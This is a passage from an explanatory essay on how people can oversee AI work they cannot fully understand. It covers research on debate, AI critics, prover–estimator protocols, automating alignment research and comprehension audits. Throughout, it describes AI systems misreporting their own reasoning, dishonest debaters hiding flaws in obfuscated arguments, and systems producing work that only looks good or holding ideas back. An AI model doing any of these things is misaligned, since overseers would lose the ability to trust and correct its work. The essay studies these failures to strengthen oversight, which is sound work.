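Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute part of this. They argue that correcting the best match across all layers can remove a real trend, because the best match's chance level rises as models get larger. For the LLaMA-1 language models, the correction changed the trend with size from 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict a drop of this kind from features of the individual models. When they compared fixed middle or final layers instead, the trend kept its original direction. They leave open whether models are converging on the same overall structure.

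Koepke and colleagues found that the overlap in neighbours collapses when researchers use many more items but keep the number of neighbours the same. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this to the harder test, since the ten photographs most similar to one dog are much more alike in a collection of 100,000 than in one of 1,000. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You and colleagues, 2026) looks for shared structure on a larger scale with a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the items. Models share many of these links, but Shi and colleagues found that about 88 percent of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree adds little to the evidence from neighbours.

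So far this is moderate evidence that models group familiar things in similar ways, but much weaker evidence about translation. The tests use ordinary photographs with captions written by people, so they leave out anything people have no words for. They also compare two AI models, not a model and a person. Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, warn that similar representations don't guarantee that a model uses human concepts in a human way. They cite a system that learned to apply the label "wolf" to pictures with snow in the background. It would agree with people about most photographs of wolves, but not about one of a wolf on grass. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a similar objection to the Platonic hypothesis and suggests testing how models use their representations in a task.

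### Human concepts inside a chess network

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) directly compared human concepts with a network that plays standard chess at grandmaster level without searching ahead. The network has 270 million parameters and 18 layers. They chose six concepts that players use, such as control of the centre and a knight outpost (a square where a knight is hard to drive away). They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, on expert-labelled positions to tell from the network's activations whether a position illustrated a concept.

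The most accurate type of probe was typically right 80 to 85 percent of the time in the early layers, but usually only 50 to 65 percent of the time by layer 15. Experts also labelled 240 positions from Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row so that players cannot rely on memorised openings. Probes trained on standard chess were less accurate on these positions. For knight outposts, for example, accuracy fell from 83.6 to 72.4 percent.

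Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network moves from human concepts to alien ones as it works towards a move. The results could also have a less dramatic explanation. The early layers still contain most of the information about where the pieces are, and a probe can use it to recognise an outpost whether or not the network does. The last layers only need to choose a move, so they may discard information that no longer affects the choice. A low score shows that a probe could not easily read a human concept from a layer, but it doesn't show that an alien concept has replaced it. Grandmasters have also learned some of AlphaZero's concepts, which suggests that people can sometimes learn what a chess network represents in unfamiliar ways.

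A language model's explanation of how it reached an answer may not match what it computed. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out the last digit, and combining them gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. A human simulator would give the same explanation, because a person would probably have done the sum that way. Nobody had trained the model to describe its own calculations, so better training might produce more accurate reports. To check, researchers would again need cases where they could find out what the model was doing without relying on its explanation.

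## Can debate and AI critics bring unfamiliar work down to questions a person can answer?

If an AI system may give a false account of its own work, its overseers can ask a second system, the critic, to look for mistakes. They then only have to decide whether the step the critic points to is wrong, rather than follow the whole work.

Christiano made this point about secure software in his exchange with Wentworth under *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. Hardly anyone can read a large program and tell whether an attacker could break into it. But a critic might claim that anyone who types a certain string of characters into the password box can log in as the administrator. Someone who can't read the code can test that claim by typing the string.

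### What a critic's silence is worth

The objection to Christiano was that confirming some flaws doesn't show that no others remain. When a critic stops reporting flaws, the programmers know only that it has stopped either finding them or mentioning them.

The value of that silence depends on what share of flaws the critic catches. Suppose half of all programs contain a serious flaw, and the critic catches 80 percent of the flawed ones and never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 programs, it objects to 40 and is silent on the other 60, of which 10 are flawed. Its silence lowers the chance of a flaw from 50 percent to about 17 percent. If it caught 99 percent of flawed programs, its silence would lower the chance to about 1 percent.

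In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike describes a way to measure how much critics help. Experimenters plant a flaw in a real piece of work and show each reviewer either the original or the flawed version, with or without a critic's help. Because they know where the flaw is, they can count how often reviewers find it. Leike reports that AI critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries, though he calls the effect subtle. He also accepts that flaws planted by people may be easier to find than those an AI system makes.

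A critic may also share the author's blind spots. KataGo practised against copies of itself without learning to defend its rings of stones, so a second copy would have been a poor critic of its play in those positions.

### A debate about prime numbers

A critic can be wrong too, so the author needs a chance to reply. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through such exchanges. Two copies of a system each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which copy wins. If one recommends a holiday in Bali, the other may object that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the first may reply that an express service takes two weeks. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

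One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 12 primes from 1 to 32, when there are 11. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and her two figures have to add up to 12, so at least one of them must be wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, and Alice has to split that range in the same way.

| Range in dispute | Alice's figure | True figure | Alice's figures for the two halves | Bob challenges |
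|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–32 | 12 | 11 | 6 and 6 | 17–32 |
| 17–32 | 6 | 5 | 3 and 3 | 25–32 |
| 25–32 | 3 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 25–28 |
| 25–28 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 27–28 |
| 27–28 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 27 |

The last question is whether 27 is prime. The judge sees that it is 3 × 9, and Alice loses. If she had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no false figure to challenge.

The judge only adds pairs of numbers and checks one number at the end. A range of 2^100 numbers, about 10^30, would take only 100 rounds. With perfect play, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the same class that interactive proofs cover. But here Bob has to know where the lie is, whereas sum-check, an interactive proof, uses random numbers to expose it.

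Practical disputes could end much the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI system that writes a large change to a program. A critic claims that one function gives the wrong value for a certain input. The system traces the calculation, and the critic disputes a single step, which relies on a library of ready-made code. The system cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company's servers run a different version. A person can check which version the servers run without reading the program.

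### When the last question contains the new concept

The judge of the prime debate knows what a prime is, and anyone can look up a version number. Irving and colleagues also consider a judge who doesn't know the terms. Two AI systems are arguing over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics called category theory, and they narrow the dispute to four statements:

1. The free functor, which turns sets into groups, is left adjoint to a forgetful functor.
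2. There is only one such forgetful functor.
3. A functor has only one left adjoint.
4. There is only one free functor that turns sets into groups.

Both systems accept the first three statements, but Alice says the fourth is the first mistake in the proof. Someone who has never heard of a functor can still see that the fourth statement follows from the other three and decide against her.

This works only if the debaters are right about the statements they agree on. A functor can have several left adjoints, but mathematicians loosely call them unique because they all have the same structure. The loose wording does no harm here, but a judge who doesn't know category theory couldn't tell. Irving and colleagues worry that a debater might slip in a statement that looks logical but hides a flaw.

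If Alice disputes the third statement instead, Bob has to define "left adjoint", and his definition will contain other terms that the judge doesn't know. Suppose each definition relies on three simpler concepts, and it takes 20 levels of definitions to reach familiar ones. Written out in full, the statement would contain 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, familiar terms. But a debate follows only one branch, so it takes only 20 steps. The length of the full statement is not a problem in itself, as long as one of the debaters knows which branch to follow.

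A debater can also use a new term in one sense at first and in a different sense later. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, found this kind of ambiguity when they tested debates between people. For AI debaters, they propose saving a copy of the debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later query the copy about what the statement meant, and the copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute.

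Some concepts have no helpful definition. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning from knowledge that comes from seeing many examples. A doctor may recognise a rash at a glance and be right nine times in ten, but be unable to give a patient an argument that justifies this confidence. Barnes and Christiano think that experts often trust a concept because it has worked well for them, and can't derive it from simpler principles.

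Irving and colleagues see a similar problem with methods of reasoning. A debater who relies on probability theory would first have to convince a judge unfamiliar with it that the theory is sound. Future arguments may depend on methods that are just as unfamiliar to people today. If nobody can break down a concept or method, the judge would have to rely on its track record, which is useful only when the conditions for outcome checks hold.

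### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the prime debate, Bob always knew which half of the range to challenge. Barnes and Christiano found in their 2020 experiments that a dishonest debater can often keep an opponent from knowing which step to challenge by using what they call an obfuscated argument. The dishonest debater breaks a false claim into many plausible steps, so that both debaters know there is a flaw somewhere but neither knows where.

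They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. The honest debater says that the number is not prime, and supports this with a quick test that works without finding the factors. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor greater than X.

At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't always tell which. If they could, they could find the factors by repeatedly narrowing the range. They can only say that there is a mistake somewhere. The dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the test works, so the judge hears the same complaint from both sides.

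Barnes and Christiano don't think that this particular trick would succeed, because a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than following the proof. They were more troubled by debates about physics problems, such as one about a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied, and the honest arguments were also long and fragile. To decide for the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a single step. If an argument has 30 independent steps and each is 99 percent likely to be right, the whole argument is right with probability

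0.99^30 ≈ 0.74.

If an argument has 30 steps and each is independently 99 percent likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.74. At 96 percent per step, it is only 0.29, and few people can tell 99 percent from 96 percent. Checking steps at random doesn't help much, because a judge who checks 20 steps out of 1,000 has only a 2 percent chance of finding the flaw if there is just one.

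New concepts make obfuscation harder to prevent. An AI system may use a short argument in its own concepts to work out that a claim is false, and it would quickly notice a mistake in that argument. An argument in familiar human terms may have a completely different structure, which the system could find as hard to follow as the judge does. Spelling out a concept in familiar terms can therefore make the whole argument harder for the honest debater to follow, even though each step is easier for the judge.

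### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules of debate so that the critic no longer has to find the flaw. They first published their protocol in June 2025 and corrected an error in the main theorem in a July 2026 revision. In the protocol, a prover called Alice argues for an answer, and an estimator called Bob only states probabilities.

1. Alice says whether the original claim is true or false, and Bob estimates the probability that it is true. Alice earns a small reward, which on average is larger the more probable Bob thinks her answer is.
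2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the claim is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination. His estimates imply a new probability for the claim they came from.
4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction Alice predicted, she gains points in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses them. Bob's score is always the reverse of hers.
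5. Alice picks one of the subclaims, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. When they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge, Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's estimate was from the person's verdict.

Later rounds count for more points, so a debater who is caught at the end can't make up for it with earlier gains.

Suppose Alice's argument has ten subclaims that all have to be true. One is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false, so the argument fails, and that each has a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90 percent is too low. Nine times in ten the person finds it true and she gains 0.1, but otherwise she loses 0.9. Her average gain is

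0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

She can't benefit from the flaw being hidden, because she doesn't know where it is either. If all ten subclaims were true and she knew it, she could challenge any of them and gain 0.1 each time.

But 0.1 is a small penalty for Bob if he has wrongly rejected the whole argument, and with 1,000 subclaims it would be only 0.001. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims can't greatly change the conclusion. Their example is whether most studies show that a drug works. Suppose 40 out of 60 do. To deny that this is a majority, Bob has to say that 10 of the 40 are wrong, which gives each of the 40 a 75 percent chance of being right. An honest Alice can then challenge any of the sound ones and gain 0.25.

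Mathematical proofs are usually unstable, because one false step can invalidate the whole proof. The protocol rejects unstable arguments, whether honest or dishonest, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard as erring on the side of safety. They suggest using Lean for the mathematical parts of a dispute and debate for the rest.

Bob also needs more computing power than Alice. With q subclaims at each step, the theorem's bound on his extra work includes the factor 2^(3q), which is 512 for three subclaims but about a billion for ten. The theorem proves that a suitable Bob exists, but the proof uses the correct answers to construct him. Developers would have to hope that training produces such a Bob without those answers. The guarantee also concerns average scores over many questions, so the verdict in any particular debate could still be wrong.

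When work rests on new concepts, the hardest assumptions to meet are that the claim breaks down into questions people can answer correctly and that an honest Alice knows the answer to every subclaim. If she knows the conclusion only through a concept that people lack, she may not be able to answer the subclaims in human terms. Prover–estimator debate stops a dishonest Alice from exploiting this, but it doesn't help an honest Alice convince the judge.

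### What the judges in the experiments lacked

Researchers have tested debate mostly on judges who lacked information. In the 2018 paper, the judge was a program that tried to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9 percent when two debaters who could see the whole image chose them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews later experiments and notes that debate helped when the debaters could consult a text hidden from the judge, but did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when nothing was hidden.

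Debate can also help people who start with mistaken beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 percent, while advice from a single AI system lowered it by 1.3 percent.

Carro and colleagues collected 507 judgments from non-experts on ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic airliners. Participants chose between two statements, then chose again after seeing the AI system Claude Opus 4.5 argue for both sides or for only one:

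| Help the judge received | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate between two copies | 41.3 percent | 57.6 percent |
| A single adviser | 51.3 percent | 48.8 percent |

The debate group started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so part of its improvement may be regression to the mean. Its final score was only modestly above chance. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 percent.

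These results give some support to Wentworth, who had argued that juries are unreliable because ordinary people often can't verify a problem in an argument even when a lawyer points it out. Another participant replied that courts may explain the criteria badly or jurors may ignore them. Carro and colleagues' judges often chose wrongly even though their criterion was simply which of two statements was true. But they lacked facts rather than concepts, since anyone can understand what it means to ask whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft.

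*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested judges that could see everything the debaters saw but had less skill. Weaker AI systems judged stronger ones' answers to programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require working out from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. For three of five pairs of systems, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100, compared with hearing only from the answer's author. It made no measurable difference for the other two.

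In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was at most slightly better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. Among the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, one judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals added no measurable benefit.

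Debate did not reliably help weaker AI judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments either. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. The reliability of AI judges matters because people won't have time to judge every debate themselves.

The grid puzzles come closest to testing whether a judge can manage without the producer's concepts. One judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved only 12.5 percent of them by itself, while the system whose answers it judged solved 62.5 percent, so it often had to assess a rule that it could not have found. If the critic pointed to an example that the rule got wrong, the judge could check by applying the rule to that example. But these rules combine familiar ideas such as shape, colour and position, so a judge can learn one from a short explanation.

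A stricter test would use judges who have never studied a field such as category theory. As in Leike's method, experimenters could take a real proof and plant an error that only someone with the field's concepts would notice. They could then see whether a debate helps the judges find it. The experimenters would have to know where the error is, so the concepts would be new only to the judges. To test debate on concepts that are new to everybody, they would need another way to learn which debater was right, such as a formal proof or an experiment.

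## How much AI alignment research can be judged without mastering its concepts?

Only some alignment research comes with an experiment or a proof that can settle disputes about it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorted research by how people can judge it, to work out how much alignment research they could safely hand over to AI systems.

People judge "number go up" research mainly by whether a score improved, such as how often a model cheats on programming tests. In "normal science", they also ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether a hypothesis fits the data, and whether the mathematics is right. Carlsmith counts much alignment research as normal science, including the finding that models trained to write insecure code became noticeably misaligned. He calls research conceptual if experiments and formal methods are of little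 help when someone has to judge it, so people can only think and argue about it. His main examples are philosophy, predictions about the future and some political debates. In alignment, they include the report on the guarded vault and the original proposal for AI debate.

Carlsmith defines conceptual research by how people can judge it, not by the kind of thinking that produced it. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it isn't conceptual research in his sense, because scientists could judge it by its predictions and its mathematics. Einstein predicted in 1915 that starlight grazing the Sun would bend by about 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian figure. Astronomers tested this during an eclipse in 1919 by measuring the positions of stars on photographs, which they could do without the new theory Einstein had needed to derive the prediction.

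So work can rest on new concepts and still be testable. Conversely, anyone can understand the claim that a company's safety measures will still work on much more capable models, but nobody can test it until those models exist.

Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging normal science and a weak one of judging conceptual research, where experts often disagree indefinitely. Research can also move between the two. Debate was only a proposal in 2018, but researchers have since tested it with real judges.

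### Using experiments to improve untestable research

Carlsmith hopes that AI systems will first automate the testable research and then use it to find better ways of judging the rest. Developers could train a model without the latest results in string theory, for example, and see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether AI critics help those people spot them. They could train a model only on data up to a certain date and test its forecasts against what happened next.

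He doesn't know how far such methods will go. He doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could judge new work in string theory, even if they divided it into small tasks and listened to AI systems debate it. String theorists might likewise be unable to judge superhuman work in their field.

When people can't judge work directly, they can look at how its author behaves on work they can judge. Suppose they can judge physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They could train a system on level 1, check that it also does well on level 2, and take this as evidence about level 3. A reader objected in the comments that a system might learn to produce work that looks good to people instead of work that is good. Both kinds of system would pass at levels 1 and 2 but produce different work at level 3.

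Carlsmith assumes that making a superintelligence safe will take important ideas that nobody can test in advance. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI system that matches the best human alignment researchers without those ideas. He compares this to building an AI system that can do physics, whose developers don't necessarily need to do much physics.

### Replies to Carlsmith

One reader thought Carlsmith underestimated how much normal science depends on conceptual thinking. The reader had looked up how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical messengers. Some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. The reader thought the shorter figure measured how long the messengers took to leave the gap between two cells, and that researchers had assumed they left by reabsorption when most of them drifted away. Repeating both experiments would reproduce both numbers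 without revealing the wrong assumption.

Carlsmith answered that somebody has to think of this explanation, but scientists could probably test it once they had heard it. The reader replied that this covers only the ideas an AI system mentions. When people ask the system whether a paper lacks an important idea, they can usually judge any idea it names, but they can't verify an answer that nothing is missing. Carlsmith thought other sciences would face the same difficulty, so companies would have good commercial reasons to solve it. The reader roughly agreed, as long as the system wasn't deliberately holding ideas back.

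Another reader considered Carlsmith's three groups a distraction from the simpler question of how easy work is to verify. This reader said people can judge an idea by collecting new evidence from outside, or by their own sense of whether it is plausible, elegant, and consistent with what is already known. In biology and geology, the few scientists with a good sense of plausibility often work out the answer early from hints, then collect increasingly direct evidence until the others have to accept it, as happened with plate tectonics. Philosophers have no such evidence to collect, so in this reader's view bad ideas in philosophy never disappear. Carlsmith accepted that ease of verification is what finally matters, but thought it important to say what makes verification easy, and he named experiments and formal methods.

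The argument about new concepts applies mostly when people judge work by its plausibility. A person who lacks a concept can't easily tell whether work that uses it is plausible, but may still recognise outside evidence. In geology, though, other geologists collected that evidence. If only an AI system can tell that an idea is promising, people may also depend on that system to suggest an experiment to test it.

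A further comment compared alignment with capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. Developers can ultimately judge capabilities by results such as revenue, and they can recover from most failures, but they have to rely on their own fallible judgment to assess alignment. Carlsmith agreed that capabilities research may well be inherently easier to automate.

### Do persuasive proposals outnumber good ones?

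Much of this disagreement had already come up under a 2022 post in which Leike proposed building a "minimal viable product" for alignment, a system just good and safe enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. He relied on his principle that judging ideas is easier than having them. A sceptic objected that training a system to write proposals that reviewers find promising also rewards it for proposals that fool them.

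Another comment illustrated the objection by counting. Suppose a proposal is a string of 10,000 bits. There are 2^10,000 such strings, and perhaps 2^200 of them are proposals that look promising to a reviewer, of which 2^100 are correct. If a system picks at random among the promising ones, the chance that its proposal is correct is

2^100 / 2^200 = 2^−100,

or about 1 in 10^30. Choosing the most promising-looking proposals would not help, because the reviewer already finds all of them promising. More time would help somewhat. By one guess, the number of persuasive proposals would fall to 2^150 if an expert studied each for five years. But that would still leave about 10^15 persuasive proposals for every correct one. All these numbers are invented.

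A defender of Leike's plan replied that the same count would apply to human authors and imply that almost everything persuasive they write is wrong. The sceptic answered that human authors can trust the thinking that led to their proposal as well as the proposal itself. The defender still found it implausible that a reviewer's skill matters only when it is nearly perfect, and both agreed that this was their main disagreement. The defender accepted that fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work when the review is short, but expected it to quickly become harder than doing good work as reviews got longer and well-informed critics joined in.

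The count is correct for a system that chooses proposals only by how they look, but it doesn't show how easily a system that is trying to be right can find a correct one. Most convincing-looking bridge designs would collapse if built, yet engineers don't choose among them at random. Carlsmith makes a similar point about employees. A manager's review may catch a programmer's honest mistakes but not a bug the programmer has hidden, so the review is enough only if the manager has good reason to think that nobody is hiding bugs.

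Cryptography was the exchange's best example of how much effort it can take to learn to judge work. The defender of Leike's plan said that recognising a good encryption method, or a successful attack on one, is clearly easier than inventing it. Another participant guessed that designing AES, a standard encryption method, took about a tenth as much effort as learning what makes an encryption method secure, and pointed out that nobody can prove AES secure even now. If that guess is right, people spent about ten times as much effort learning to judge (L) as producing AES itself (G). But cryptographers can use the same knowledge to judge every later design, and a student can learn it in a few years.

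Leike considered it much more important to avoid accepting bad proposals than to recognise every good one. If reviewers wrongly reject nine good proposals out of ten, developers can compensate by running the system ten times as long, but they can't make up for acting on a disastrous proposal. He didn't think people could reject every bad proposal by themselves, but he was more optimistic about people working with AI assistants that look for flaws.

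### Grading answers to unpublished questions

AI systems have now written enough research for people to compare ways of judging it. The easiest way is to score it. In one experiment, several AI agents worked in parallel on a method for training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Their developers reported that the agents outperformed a limited human baseline. The judges only had to measure how well the trained model performed.

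Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, wanted to test research that has no such score. They thought ordinary peer review was too unreliable, noting that about half of the papers accepted in the NeurIPS experiments with two committees would have failed a second round of review. They instead took two papers that were under submission to NeurIPS and not yet public, gave each paper's main question to an AI agent, and asked the original authors to review the agent's answer. They call this a shadow evaluation.

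One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them, a topic closely related to alignment. The other was how to detect when data in a table differ from the data a model usually receives. Both agents used the model Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, graphics processors for experiments, and internet access. They read the literature, fixed their own technical problems and ran hundreds of experiments. The original authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

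The agents started with ideas much like the authors' own, but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours after small, weak tests. One agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Its reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol led to similar failures. Kirgis and colleagues also read the agents' logs and code, and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results.

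These reviewers were unusually well qualified because they had spent months answering the same questions themselves before they judged an answer. Few overseers would have time to do this, and nobody could produce superhuman work themselves before judging it.

The agents' main faults, however, did not take months of preparation to notice. Each agent could send its paper to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished document. In fifteen rounds, the AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections the authors later made. The authors knew which faults mattered most, but the AI reviewer listed the most serious objections alongside many trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

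Kirgis and colleagues take this as a sign that judging AI research is easier than producing it. They add that they can't tell how good the AI reviewer was, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. To find out, they would have to show it some good papers too.

The study covered only two papers, so it gives just an early indication of what agents could do in mid-2026. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat it with newer models. The authors also knew that AI systems had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Because the agents fell short of good human research, the study doesn't show how well people would judge research better than their own.

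### Too much to read, or too hard to understand?

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the amount of AI output could overwhelm human reviewers long before any of it is too difficult for experts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code. One OpenAI researcher has written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

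Bodkin and colleagues measured the effect on reviewers in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when they could detect no AI-written code, with the second quarter of 2026. The typical regular contributor submitted 183 percent more code. People still reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, but the number of comments per line on these changes fell to 46 percent of its earlier level. For changes that showed signs of AI use, it fell to 36 percent. The 42 accounts that used automation to submit very large numbers of changes got much less attention, and at most 7 percent of their changes received any comments on particular lines.

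If the typical contributor submits 2.83 times as much code and each line gets 36 to 46 percent as many comments, the total number of comments is about 1.0 to 1.3 times what it was. This estimate is very rough because the figures come from different calculations. It suggests that reviewers are spreading about the same amount of attention over nearly three times as much code. Fewer comments per line could also mean that the code has become longer without becoming more complicated, or that AI tools now catch small faults before a person sees them.

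The data suggest that volume is already a problem, but they can't show that difficulty will come later. Mathematicians already find some AI-written papers unintelligible. Bad writing may be as much the cause as new concepts, since both reviewers in the shadow evaluation also complained that the agents' papers were hard to follow. If volume comes first, each piece of work might take little effort to learn (L), but the effort of examining all of it (C) could still be more than people can manage.

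### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose to deal with this by testing people instead of their work. In a comprehension audit, independent experts pick an important piece of a company's AI research, such as an experiment or a change to how it trains models. They study it without telling the staff responsible, then call those staff to a meeting at short notice. The meeting resembles a doctoral oral exam and might last 90 minutes. The staff have to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to analyse it or answer questions.

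For each important aspect of the work, at least one person must be able to answer questions about it, but nobody has to understand everything. The audit requires deep understanding of the design, the code and the research process, and reasonable familiarity with the results. If the staff fail, the company has to stop developing that work and hold back any release that depends on it until the staff understand it. Repeated failures would stop the whole unit from releasing anything.

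The auditors would examine only a sample. If staff would fail 25 percent of all possible audits, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If staff would fail 5 percent, the same chance would require 90 audits. A fairly small number of audits can therefore reveal a general loss of understanding, but it could easily miss one dangerous piece of work that nobody understood.

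Bodkin and colleagues discuss several objections to the audits. Staff might cram for the meeting, so the notice has to be short, and auditors have to ask what the staff understood when they approved the work. Auditors paid by the company might be lenient, so ideally the company should not choose them. Staff might take the blame for a system they could not control, so a failure must not count against them personally. Competing companies might gradually weaken the audits unless a government required them. Bodkin and colleagues also acknowledge that no company has tried such an audit and that the grading rules need refining.

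Another objection is that AI systems could review each other's work much faster than people can. Bodkin and colleagues answer that nobody has yet shown this to be safe. That is a good reason not to rely on AI review alone, but it doesn't show that human understanding would catch what AI reviewers miss. Staff may also have learned how the work functions from the AI system that produced it. They could then give a fluent but wrong explanation, and the auditors would notice only if they had worked out the correct one themselves.

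The audits also don't require staff to explain why a model behaves as it does, or to understand deep learning better than the rest of the industry. Suppose an AI system devises a training method that works because of a concept no human has. The staff could pass by explaining each step of the method and its measured results, even if the danger lay in the reason it works. Without this exemption, hardly anyone could pass, because researchers can't fully explain the models they already build.
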